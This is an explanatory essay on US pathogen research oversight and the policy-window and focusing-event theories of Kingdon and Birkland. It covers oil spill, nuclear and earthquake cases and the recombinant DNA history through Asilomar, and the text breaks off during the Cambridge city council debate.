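# Focusing events and policy windows in pathogen research oversight, and what they imply for AI incidents

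## Pathogen research oversight and the kinds of rule it uses

Pathogen research oversight is the body of laws, policies and professional rules that govern laboratory work with bacteria, viruses and toxins that can cause serious disease. In the United States it has developed piecemeal since the mid-1970s, and more harmful events have not consistently led to stronger rules. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered vials of plague bacteria by mail. The order injured nobody, and the following year Congress passed a statute controlling the transfer of dangerous pathogens. COVID-19 has killed more than a million Americans, and scientists and politicians still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yet the changes to research oversight since the pandemic have mostly been conditions on federal research money, which laboratories without that funding can largely ignore.

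Political scientists explain mismatches of this sort with the theory of policy windows, which are short periods when a problem, a ready solution and political willingness come together. The theory can also be tried on the AI incidents of 2026. To use it, we need to know what kind of rule each event produced, because "oversight" ranges from informal promises among virologists to federal criminal law.

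### Accidents, misuse and containment

Specialists divide concerns about pathogen research into biosafety and biosecurity. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) provides the current official definitions. Biosafety means the practices, controls and containment equipment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure or release, for example through a torn glove. Biosecurity means keeping control of dangerous agents, and of critical information about them, to prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release, so a missing vial is a biosecurity problem at least until someone finds out where it went.

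Gain-of-function research raises both worries. In this debate, the term means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or harder to counter. An accident could release the altered pathogen, and a published method could help somebody else make it. Officials use a broader term, dual-use research of concern, for legitimate life sciences research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm.

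Containment is the main tool of biosafety, and American laboratories grade it on a four-step scale. The scale comes from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish together. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing from the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, sets out the levels:

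- Biosafety level 1 suits well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill. Staff usually work on an open bench.
- Level 2 suits agents of moderate hazard. The laboratory restricts entry while work is going on, and staff carry out any procedure that might splash or create an aerosol inside a cabinet or similar equipment.
- Level 3 suits agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The building itself needs special engineering.
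- Level 4 suits exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease and often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus.

A separate scale of four risk groups rates the organism, while the biosafety level describes the precautions for a project. The institution chooses the level in consultation with the scientist in charge, after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. In 2022, the federal register of places that handle the most tightly controlled pathogens listed 187 organizations with level 3 laboratories and 8 with level 4 laboratories. The national totals may well be higher, since a laboratory that handles none of those pathogens need not register. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the country had no national standards for designing, building or running high-containment laboratories.

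### Who does the overseeing

Federal agencies share oversight of pathogen research. CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins, called "select agents". There were 68 on the list in August 2024. The program's 2022 register held 234 organizations and 8,516 individuals. Each organization must write biosafety, biosecurity and incident response plans, which the program reviews.

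NIH oversees a much larger volume of ordinary work through its grants. It relies on Institutional Biosafety Committees, local panels that review experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. For the riskiest research, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes policies that apply across the funding agencies, sometimes with advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The July 2026 policy also requires scientists to attest in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous gain-of-function research. An institutional panel of at least five people must assess doubtful cases, and a single national review body then makes a recommendation to the funder.

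The Congressional Research Service calls pathogen research oversight a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. In 2024 it found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the select agent program.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Pathogen research oversight has repeatedly used six kinds of rule, listed here from least to most legal force: voluntary pauses, guidelines, funding conditions, executive orders, regulations and statutes.

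Scientists can start a voluntary pause by agreeing to stop a class of experiments for a time. The pause applies only to those who agree to it, and they can resume whenever they like. A scientist who carries on with the experiments may lose standing with colleagues or have trouble with journals, but breaks no law. A funder can also impose a pause, which differs legally because money is at stake. After the White House halted funding for certain influenza and coronavirus experiments in October 2014, one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying the projects it thought the halt covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

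A guideline is a written rule of good practice that agencies and professional bodies can issue and revise without new legal authority. The containment manual is a guideline. Its text is advisory, and it sets no penalty for laboratories that depart from it. However, guidance tends to become binding in practice once funders and employers require it.

Agencies usually make guidance binding through funding conditions. An agency writes the rule into the terms of a grant or contract, and anyone who accepts the money must follow it. The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA are the oldest major example. NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of award, despite their title. An institution that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects that somebody else funds. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing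 them with a policy that would also cover unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions but keep the same legal footing.

Violators of a funding condition can lose a great deal of money. Under the July 2026 policy, agencies may revoke current funding immediately and bar the offender from federal life sciences funds for up to five years. They may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole institution. Recipients must confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to claims under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government. These penalties could hurt a university that depends on federal grants more than a civil fine under a statute would, so the legal force of a rule doesn't determine how severe its penalties are.

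Funding conditions lack permanence because the executive branch can rewrite them without Congress, and it has done so repeatedly. The July 2026 policy replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 in one document. The 2024 policy had been due to take effect only in May 2025, the month President Trump ordered its replacement.

That order was Executive Order 14292. An executive order is a written command from the president to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Officials who defy it risk their jobs. It normally affects a private laboratory only after an agency has turned it into a funding condition or a regulation, so it ranks above the funding condition because the president commands the agencies, not because it has wider reach. It can change what those agencies do quickly. Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded work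 on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2026 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency could set its own requirements. The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature. President Biden's order of October 2023 on artificial intelligence, which also dealt with synthetic DNA, lasted until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

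Regulations bind private parties directly. An agency can issue a regulation only if a statute authorizes it. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and justify the final text, which opponents can challenge in court. Repealing a regulation requires much the same process. The select agent regulations apply to companies and universities regardless of who funds the work, and the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services can fine individuals or organizations that break them.

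Statutes are the highest kind of rule discussed here. Congress enacts them with the president's signature or over a veto. A statute can bind anyone within federal jurisdiction and can carry prison terms, as the select agent statutes do. It stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress passes another act to remove it. Congress often lets an agency handle the parts that may need to change. For example, the select agent statutes require CDC and the Department of Agriculture to review the list at least every two years. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that making any list requires already knowing what to worry about. Statutes also vary in what they regulate. Section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, on which the July 2026 policy partly rests, covers the government's own policies and funding for pathogen research, so it did not create a general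 licensing system for private laboratories.

One rule can move through several of these steps. Screening synthetic DNA orders for sequences that could be used to make a dangerous pathogen began as a voluntary industry practice. The 2023 executive order called for a federal framework, which the White House published in 2024. A stricter policy replaced it in November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must use verified screening software to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Bills in both chambers of Congress would take the rule to the last step. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to national security concern in both parties, industry support for binding requirements, and biosecurity incidents.

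### Privately funded research

The system's largest gap comes from its reliance on grants. A company that takes no federal research money and works with a pathogen outside the select agent list falls under neither the NIH Guidelines nor the gain-of-function policy. The July 2026 policy "strongly" encourages such institutions to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failure to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money, but this gives little incentive to a firm that doesn't plan to seek any.

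It is uncertain how much research escapes the rules. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. The Congressional Research Service cautions that nobody knows how much of that quarter would count as high-risk under the federal definitions. The share may be small. The gap is also narrower at universities, which must now report potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects to their main federal funder every year, even when the money comes from elsewhere.

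NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal support. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research by all American entities would require further statutory action.

DNA screening has the same limit. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Firms that screen then have to compete with firms that don't. The Government Accountability Office and the NSABB have recommended extending oversight to some privately funded research. Defenders of the current rules say new requirements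 would raise costs, could hold back innovation, and might push research to countries with looser rules.

### Triggers and responses, 1974 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service observes that the government developed many of these policies and guidelines in response to specific events. The main episodes are these:

| Year | Trigger | Response | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Fears about recombinant DNA | Scientists suspend some experiments | Voluntary pause |
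| 1976 | The same fears | NIH Guidelines | Guideline, enforced as a funding condition |
| 1995–97 | Mail order for plague bacteria | Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996; transfer rules | Statute and regulation |
| 2001–02 | September 11 attacks and anthrax letters | USA PATRIOT Act; Bioterrorism Act of 2002 | Statutes |
| 2011–12 | Studies of H5N1 bird flu in ferrets | Flu researchers suspend work; first policy on dual-use research of concern | Voluntary pause; funding policy |
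| 2014 | H5N1 debate and accidents in government laboratories | Halt to funding of selected gain-of-function research | Pause imposed by the funder |
| 2017 | Review begun during the 2014 pause | Case-by-case review of proposals | Funding condition |
| 2022 | COVID-19 | Section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 | Statute on federal research policy and funding |
| 2024 | COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin | Unified policy on dual-use and enhanced pathogens | Funding condition |
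| 2025 | The same dispute | Executive Order 14292 | Executive order |
| July 2026 | Executive Order 14292 | Ban on federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding condition |
| November 2026 | Executive Order 14292 | DNA synthesis screening policy | Funding condition |

The table includes only events that were followed by a policy response. It omits laboratory accidents that changed nothing, so it cannot show how often an alarming event produces a rule. The order of events also does not prove that a trigger caused the response listed beside it, because several of these measures drew on proposals or reviews already under way.

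## How an event opens a policy window: the theory of Kingdon and Birkland

The theory of policy windows comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who wanted to know why the federal government takes up some issues and neglects others for years. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mostly on health and transportation. He published his account in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

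Kingdon adapted his model from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe how universities and similar organizations make decisions. In it, problems, solutions and people with decisions to make move through an organization separately, and which of them meet depends heavily on timing. A solution can therefore be older than the problem it solves. Kingdon thought Washington worked in much the same way. Someone may promote a rule for a decade and then need only an event to attach it to.

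### Three streams and a window

Political scientists call Kingdon's account the multiple streams framework, because it divides policymaking into three largely independent streams of activity: problems, policies and politics.

The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. Indicators, such as the unemployment rate or a yearly count of laboratory exposures, can draw attention to an issue. So can feedback, which is what officials learn from evaluating existing programs. However, a worsening indicator often goes unnoticed without an additional push, which in Kingdon's theory comes from focusing events.

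The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups develop, often long before any politician shows interest. A proposal has better prospects if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and doesn't cost too much, according to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review that takes these criteria from later work on the framework.

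The politics stream changes with elections, new administrations, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines the national mood as what elected officials think the public wants, so a politician can respond to a mood that opinion polls would not confirm.

A policy window is a time when somebody can join the three streams. It can open in the problem stream, after a disaster makes politicians look for something to do. It can also open in the politics stream without a disaster, for example when a new president brings in officials who like a proposal that their predecessors rejected.

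Kingdon called joining a solution to a problem "coupling", and he thought it usually took a policy entrepreneur, a person or group who invests time, energy and money in promoting a solution. SuperSummary, a commercial study guide to Kingdon's book, divides the entrepreneur's work into advocacy, which is arguing for the proposal, and brokerage, which is bringing together the people whose agreement it needs. The entrepreneur has to do most of the preparation before the window opens. After a disaster, the entrepreneur typically argues that existing policy failed and that the favored proposal would have prevented or reduced the harm. This argument may be true, but it can appeal to people even if no one has investigated the disaster.

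The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a resource for campaigners, lists the main reasons from Kingdon's book that windows close. People may believe they have fixed the problem, or they may try to act, get nowhere and give up. The crisis may pass, or an important official may leave. Advocates may also be unable to settle on a single proposal. Success on one issue can open windows for neighboring issues, since politicians like to repeat a successful approach.

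Kingdon mainly explained how issues reach the agenda, but an issue can reach it without leading to a rule. According to Signé, Nicole Herweg and colleagues addressed this in 2015 by proposing two windows. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a policy and gets a proposal considered. In the decision window, supporters have to get it adopted, and vetoes and party majorities become very important. Øvald's 2024 revision holds that the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, with the content left to bargaining.

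The second window especially matters for the choice between a statute and weaker rules, because only a statute has to pass Congress. The same burst of attention might therefore be enough for a guideline but far too little for a statute.

### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things. The first was a crisis or disaster, which could "bowl over" everything else on the agenda. The second was a symbol that suddenly caught on. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for expensive medical technology when people were already vaguely worried about rising health costs. The third was a personal experience that made an issue vivid to a policymaker, such as a serious illness in the family.

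Kingdon thought such events did little by themselves and needed what he called an accompaniment, such as an existing concern or a similar event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) recounts Kingdon's evidence from aviation. A plane crash gets more attention than car accidents that kill more people in total, because the deaths happen in one place at one time. Disasters close together in time also reinforce each other. In Kingdon's transportation interviews, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a midair collision in San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year.

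Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found Kingdon's category too loose to measure, so in 1997 he restricted it to disasters and similar events. His definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, has five parts.

The event is "sudden", as an earthquake is. A disease that spreads over months usually becomes known through indicators, but the boundary isn't sharp. The swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 escalated quickly enough to reach the agenda much as a disaster does. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition, despite its very large effect on attention.

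It is "relatively rare". People and institutions get used to things that happen every week, and specialists already have routines for them.

A focusing event is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms". This wording matters for pathogen research because it includes near-misses. The 1995 mail order for plague bacteria qualifies because people could easily imagine what a different customer might have done with them.

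The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", meaning people who share something other than where they live. Examples are the residents of a town near a laboratory and the patients who depend on one drug.

Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so the organizations responsible can't prepare their account first. By contrast, if a laboratory reports an accident confidentially to its regulator but journalists find out three years later, officials have had that time to settle on an interpretation.

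Birkland called an event with these features a "potential" focusing event because an event can have all of them and still change nothing. We can identify a potential focusing event on the day it happens, but only its later effects show how much focusing it did. Birkland has generally looked for those effects in the two years after the event, though he accepts that some fade sooner and others take much longer.

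### Earthquakes, hurricanes and ready solutions

*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) draws its evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland measured how much the agenda in each policy area grew after an event, without studying in detail what people said about it. He then tried to explain the growth. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland 2005), list the explanatory variables as media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the event, the number of voices mobilized to discuss it, and the tone of the discussion toward existing policy. Scope means how many people the event might reasonably affect, including those it has not yet harmed.

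He found that the model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and that the tone of discussion mattered more for earthquakes. In congressional hearings, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who discussed earthquakes in general talked mainly about the national program for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief whether they were discussing a particular hurricane or hurricanes in general, and they said much less than earthquake witnesses about preventing the next disaster.

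The laws followed the same pattern. Birkland's slides list 16 laws, studies and programs that followed earthquakes between 1933 and 1994. They include the Field Act, a California law on school construction passed after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and four California laws and a bridge-strengthening program that followed the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. He found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992. Congress created a national earthquake program in 1977 but no equivalent for windstorms until 2004.

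Birkland attributes the gap mainly to expertise and organization. The community of engineers and seismologists working on earthquakes was large, while its hurricane counterpart was small. The earthquake experts pressed for a national program, with help from well-placed policy entrepreneurs such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. They could also offer stronger buildings, whereas reducing hurricane damage often meant restricting where people could build. Earthquakes also arrive without warning, which increases dread, and several large ones struck parts of California where the same officials and experts could learn from each.

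The earlier San Francisco earthquake of 1906 supports his argument. It was far deadlier than the one at Long Beach, yet Birkland lists no law that followed it. Local boosters played down the danger, and structural engineering became an established discipline only after 1933. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained very little that could be coupled with the catastrophe in the problem stream.

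The list is weaker evidence that particular earthquakes caused particular laws. California's Seismic Safety Commission Act came four years after the San Fernando earthquake, and its law on unreinforced masonry buildings came three years after an earthquake at Coalinga. Both came later than the two-year period in which Birkland usually looks for effects. Other things change over that much time, and a persistent group of engineers might eventually have won some of these laws without a new disaster.

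### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil into waters that most Americans thought of as pristine. Legislation on oil spill cleanup had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed policy on preventing and responding to spills.

Birkland attributes much of the *Exxon Valdez* spill's effect to images. Broadcasters could send live pictures of oiled birds and blackened beaches from Alaska, which would have been difficult twenty years earlier. The same amount of oil in an industrial harbor might have looked like more damage to a place already spoiled. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and were more likely to name specific spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about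 oil spills as a general problem and avoided connecting it to the *Exxon Valdez*.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss the accident before Congress than the oil companies later were to discuss their spill. One reactor had lost coolant and some of its fuel had melted. It is widely considered the worst nuclear power accident in American history, but it caused no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Industry representatives argued that the accident was a success because the plant's layers of backup protection had worked. Their opponents regarded a partial meltdown as a warning, but they had no photographs comparable to those of oiled birds to settle the dispute.

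The two policy areas were also in different states, which the idea of a policy monopoly helps describe. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced the idea in work on why policies stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes a policy monopoly as a small group of officials and interest groups who control both how an issue is defined and who takes part in deciding it. They typically present the problem as mostly solved, with only technical details left. Outsiders find these details dull or lack the expertise to join in. Insiders who lose an argument have reason to keep quiet, because complaining elsewhere would bring in more people and reduce their own influence.

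Such an arrangement can last a long time because senior politicians can attend to only a few issues at a time. They leave the rest to specialists, who handle many subjects at once and out of public view. A monopoly breaks down when excluded groups redefine the issue and find a more sympathetic audience, perhaps a court or another congressional committee. A disaster can help them do this by making a technical subject look like a public danger. Research is an obvious candidate for a policy monopoly when only its practitioners can readily assess its hazards.

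Nuclear power had been a policy monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the technology, and a single joint committee of Congress dominated policy, supported by a public image of cheap and safe electricity. Baumgartner and Jones found that this monopoly had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, and that civilian nuclear power was by then "for all practical purposes, dead". Several congressional committees and a new regulator had taken over, and supporters and opponents had hardened their positions. This chronology is evidence against the popular belief that the accident destroyed the American nuclear industry, although the accident may have sped up an existing decline.

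Visible damage is the simplest explanation for the contrast with the *Exxon Valdez*, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the cases also differed in how polarized the policy area was and in whether Congress had legislation waiting. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these three differences. If Congress had had no oil spill bills before it when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, the pictures would have been just as distressing, but the law might have taken much longer to pass.

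### Attention, new rules and learning

An event can lead to more attention, a new rule or learning, and people often fail to distinguish these results when they say that it "changed everything". Researchers can measure attention by counting news stories, bills or witnesses, and a new rule is easy to identify. Learning, which means that policymakers apply new information or ideas to their decisions, is the hardest to establish. DeLeo and colleagues separate instrumental learning, which concerns whether existing policy tools work, from social learning, which concerns what the problem is and what causes it. They warn that a new law doesn't prove that either kind of learning occurred, because many laws just send more money to programs that nobody has evaluated.

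School shootings regularly draw attention but lead to little change in policy. After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, parents and school funding, among other causes. Congress responded with tougher criminal penalties and money for school security. Birkland explains that Congress had few other realistic options, because the First Amendment protects violent entertainment, the National Rifle Association could block effective gun control, and local governments run the schools. The law therefore reflected the tools available to Congress more than any finding about why the shooting had happened.

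The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows that a rule can come before learning. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks, but the commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year later and reported in 2004. Congress could act quickly because the policy stream already contained many proposals. Conservatives had wanted many of the Act's provisions for years, and aviation security specialists already knew most of the ideas that Congress considered in their field after the attacks.

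Learning can also occur without a new rule, for example when a laboratory changes its procedures after an accident that nobody outside hears about. We will miss this kind of learning if we count only statutes and policies.

### How long attention lasts

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public concern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. People discover a problem with alarm and want it solved. They then begin to see what solving it would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, often while the problem remains.

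Both sides in a policy dispute can use this cycle. Advocates of change have reason to put forward as many ideas as they can while the alarm lasts, while their opponents can often wait. Birkland gives the example of the National Rifle Association, which responds to shootings by condemning attempts to exploit a tragedy and warning against hasty decisions. The warning against haste is sometimes correct, which makes it effective even when the person giving it never intends to decide. Birkland disagrees with Downs about the end of the cycle. He thinks an event can lead to institutions that outlast the public's interest, as those created by the Oil Pollution Act did.

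O'Donovan (2017), as summarized by DeLeo and colleagues, found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. This finding fits Kingdon's observation about the two air disasters. It also fits the national earthquake program of 1977, which Birkland attributes in his slides to several earthquakes. The experience of neighboring jurisdictions can contribute too. Two of the California laws of 1986, for example, followed an earthquake in Mexico City.

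Birkland suggests, however, that events may stop focusing attention if they become frequent, because people no longer find them surprising. The theory therefore predicts a greater response to a second or third accident, but possibly a smaller one to a thirtieth. Nobody has established how many events it takes for the response to start shrinking, and the number probably differs between policy areas.

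### The problem of hindsight

Critics can fairly object that researchers recognize focusing events only afterwards. If we call an event "focusing" because policy changed, the claim that focusing events change policy is circular. Calling events "potential" avoids the circularity, but we still can't tell which ones will matter. Birkland concedes that his theory and Kingdon's are both entirely "retrodictive", meaning they explain the past but do not forecast. He also admits that researchers tend to study policy areas prone to disasters, so they see relatively few areas in which nothing happens.

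The wider framework has a similar weakness. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or standard accounts of the framework, but judging by the abstracts, only 334 applied it. They also report criticism that applications lack rigor and that scholars use the same words for different things. The concepts are so flexible that an author who looks for three streams and an entrepreneur can find them behind almost any law. To address this, other scholars have proposed measurable signs for each stream, such as sudden changes in an indicator or the strength of organized opposition.

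Birkland revised his own view in a 2019 conference paper that he labeled a work in progress. He now wants to drop symbols and personal experiences from the definition and keep only sudden, harmful and unexpected events. More importantly, he no longer assumes that an event brings new information about causes, making the problem less ambiguous and leaving policymakers with fewer solutions to choose from. He now thinks events often remain ambiguous. For example, photographs of the *Exxon Valdez* spill are compatible with blaming weak regulation, an inattentive crew, or the country's appetite for oil, and each explanation calls for a different policy.

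In Birkland's revised account, large events also become symbols over time. Once "9/11" or "Katrina" has become shorthand, people on different sides can give it whatever meaning suits their goals. Birkland expects the number of proposed solutions to grow immediately after an event and then shrink, as people discover which ones are unconstitutional, unaffordable or politically hopeless. An event may break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend, but it does not guarantee change.

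It is still unclear whether agreement about the cause of a disaster makes policy action more likely. Signé, summarizing Birkland's earlier work, lists clarity about causes and harms among the factors that affect an event's influence on the agenda. But Birkland now argues that some ambiguity can help, because people who disagree about the cause can still support the same measure for different reasons. If the cause were perfectly clear, the side that stood to lose might resist harder. He offers this hypothesis tentatively, and the paper does not test it systematically, so I would not treat agreement about the cause as a requirement for action.

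### Features to check in each episode

Hindsight does less damage if we record an event's features before considering what the government did about it. Seven features follow from the work of Kingdon, Birkland and their successors:

- Suddenness: the event happened at an identifiable time, and the problem did not just build up through indicators.
- Visible harm: people died, fell ill or lost something, and the public could see it. A near-miss can qualify as a potential focusing event, but Three Mile Island suggests that its meaning will be easier to dispute.
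- Simultaneous knowledge: the public and policymakers found out at about the same time, before the organizations involved could settle on an explanation.
- Agreed cause: the main participants accepted roughly the same account of what went wrong and who was responsible.
- Ready solution: somebody had already worked out a specific proposal that the government had the power to adopt.
- Organized advocates and opponents: groups with access to policymakers pushed for the proposal or against it. An existing policy monopoly counts as opposition if its members prefer to keep control.
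- Legislative vehicle: a bill to which Congress could attach the proposal was already moving. This feature matters only for statutes.

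## Recombinant DNA: a feared hazard that ended in guidelines

The first episode in the table had almost none of the features just listed. Nobody fell ill, and the scientists who raised the alarm had discussed their concerns among themselves for three years before going to the press. They also designed the guidelines, which were already in force when Congress began to seriously consider a law.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, such as a toad gene and a loop of bacterial DNA. A bacterium that takes up the combined molecule copies it every time it divides, so a laboratory can produce many copies of a chosen gene and sometimes the protein it encodes.

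### From a telephone call to a public pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

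Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, so many people had already been accidentally exposed to the virus. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts that about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence in January 1973 and found no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million vaccine recipients. This was reassuring about the virus, but it could not show what SV40's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

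The question came up in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told the meeting about an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the subject. They also agreed to publish the request, which *Science* printed in September.

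The Academy asked Berg to take charge. He and six other scientists met for a single day in April 1974, and in July they released their conclusions, usually called the Berg letter, at a press conference. They made four recommendations:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell.
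- They should "carefully weigh" experiments that link other animal DNA to such self-copying molecules.
- The director of NIH should set up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists in the field should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

The scientists' third recommendation proposed NIH as the regulator in the same document that announced the problem. NIH was also the regulator they knew best, since it already paid for most of the research and chose projects on the advice of other scientists. In Kingdon's terms, Berg and his colleagues were policy entrepreneurs who had coupled a problem to a solution before any politician had taken an interest in either.

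### Asilomar

About 150 people attended the international meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. About 90 were Americans, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg had the final say on invitations. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Besides physical containment, participants discussed biological containment, which meant using bacteria, viruses or carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted the idea vigorously. It helped because researchers could resume work without putting every experiment in a scarce high-security room.

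On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if the scientists failed to agree. One described negligence lawsuits and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to show that they could finish what they had started. If he is right, the prospect of outside regulation helped bring about the agreement, which then made such regulation seem less necessary.

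The organizers wrote a statement overnight. On the last morning, a large majority voted to resume work with appropriate safeguards, and four or five people opposed the final text. One was James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier. The next day, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

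The scientists had less success in calming the public. Time's 1977 report *Doomsday* describes a burst of frightening headlines after Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held his first hearings about two months later. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law journal article. Late in 1975, he and two Republican senators proposed a commission to study advances of this kind, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

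### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The advisory committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules and settled on a draft in December. Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that year, then insisted on a public hearing, though the law did not require one for guidelines and many scientists resented it. NIH published the final Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the others a level of physical containment based on estimated hazard, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most. Many experiments also required weakened organisms.

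NIH issued the Guidelines before completing an environmental impact statement, which exposed it to a lawsuit. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he did not wait because researchers were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreement, and opponents in several towns were threatening to seek local restrictions or bans if no federal standard appeared soon.

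The Guidelines applied only to research under NIH's control. In July Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits of New York urged President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. The other federal research agencies readily agreed to use them after an interagency committee began meeting that autumn, but the Guidelines still did not cover privately funded laboratories.

### Cambridge writes its own law

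The local restrictions that Fredrickson feared came closest to stopping research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, but several of its biologists objected, including members of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War. In June 1976 a local newspaper ran the dispute on its cover, and a secretary showed the story to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

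Vellucci knew little molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years, once proposing to pave over Harvard Yard to ease the city's parking problem. The council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH released its Guidelines, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city.

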